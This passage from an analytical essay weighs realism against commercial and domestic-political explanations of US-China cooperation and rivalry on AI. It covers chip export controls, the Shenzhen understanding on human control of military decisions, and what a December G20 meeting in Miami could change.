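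Commercial pressure explains the swings in American policy better than realism does, but realism better explains what stayed constant. The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, and the Trump administration has also withheld the best chips from China, although the two presidents agreed on little else and Nvidia objected to both administrations' controls. Lobbying seems to have changed which chips can be sold to China without ending the restrictions.

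Company leaders' calls for caution complicate this test of the theory. In September, Amodei called for slower development but also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". ABC News reported both statements. Each man might benefit from looking responsible, and neither had a Chinese company's promise to slow down too.

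Domestic politics gives both presidents reason to welcome an agreement whatever it contains. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, when the American public was growing more worried about AI. Xi faced economic trouble at home in May. CSIS, a Washington research institute, judged in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that his talk of stability was meant to extend the trade truce, buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. These aims give a vulnerable country a motive to look cooperative, but a government that sincerely wanted calm would have them too.

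Mixed behaviour may also occur because nobody is fully in charge. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) described divisions in Trump's cabinet over how to handle a scandal about advanced American chips reaching China. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions. On this view, Commerce issued a rule while the Treasury was trying to improve relations because the departments were poorly coordinated, not as part of a strategy.

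Bessent's reaction counts against that reading. He had the most to lose if the rule damaged the summit, yet he welcomed the rule afterwards and said that remote access "has been curtailed". He also insisted that competition would not affect the military understanding. This suggests that the government knows it is competing and cooperating at the same time.

Divisions within each government matter more for whether it will keep its promises. Bessent runs the Treasury, but the Pentagon would have to carry out any limit on military decisions. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to the foreign ministry, which usually speaks about AI governance. The Soviet case showed how much diplomats' assurances can differ from what generals are doing. An order from either military command to carry out the Shenzhen promise would be stronger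 evidence of commitment than another statement from either foreign ministry.

Chinese domestic rules leave a similar gap. The 2023 regulations on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt organisations that develop models without offering them publicly. The rules show that Beijing is willing to restrain its companies, often strictly, but they don't limit secret research or military use.

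Some observers expect rivalry to limit cooperation less. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the May summit had made dialogue on the subject more pragmatic. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, was more cautious. She told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes ambitious joint action very difficult. The agreements so far fit her description better than the commentary's.

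### What the Miami meeting could change

As of 5 December 2026, Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade may take up most of their time, since the tariff truce and planned cuts in import duties are still unsettled. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that they have also agreed to draw up an action plan for U.S.-China relations.

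Another friendly statement about human control would add almost nothing to those from Lima and Shenzhen. A joint text on military decisions would be more useful, particularly if it specified whether the promise covers individual attacks, because either government could then accuse the other of a specific breach. A published list of incidents that each side must report, with named offices to receive the warnings, would also be more useful.

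None of these steps would count against realism, because none would change who is ahead. The theory would face a real test if the two presidents agreed to declare their largest training runs in advance, or if Washington gave up part of its advantage in chips in return for inspections. There is little sign of either. The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill and seeking Trump's approval.

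If Congress passes those controls before Miami, the analyst should watch whether Beijing keeps the incident channel open. Suspending it in protest would show that China treats the channel as a favour to Washington, which it can withdraw when relations sour. If China denounced the controls but kept the channel open, that would show it wants the warnings for its own safety.
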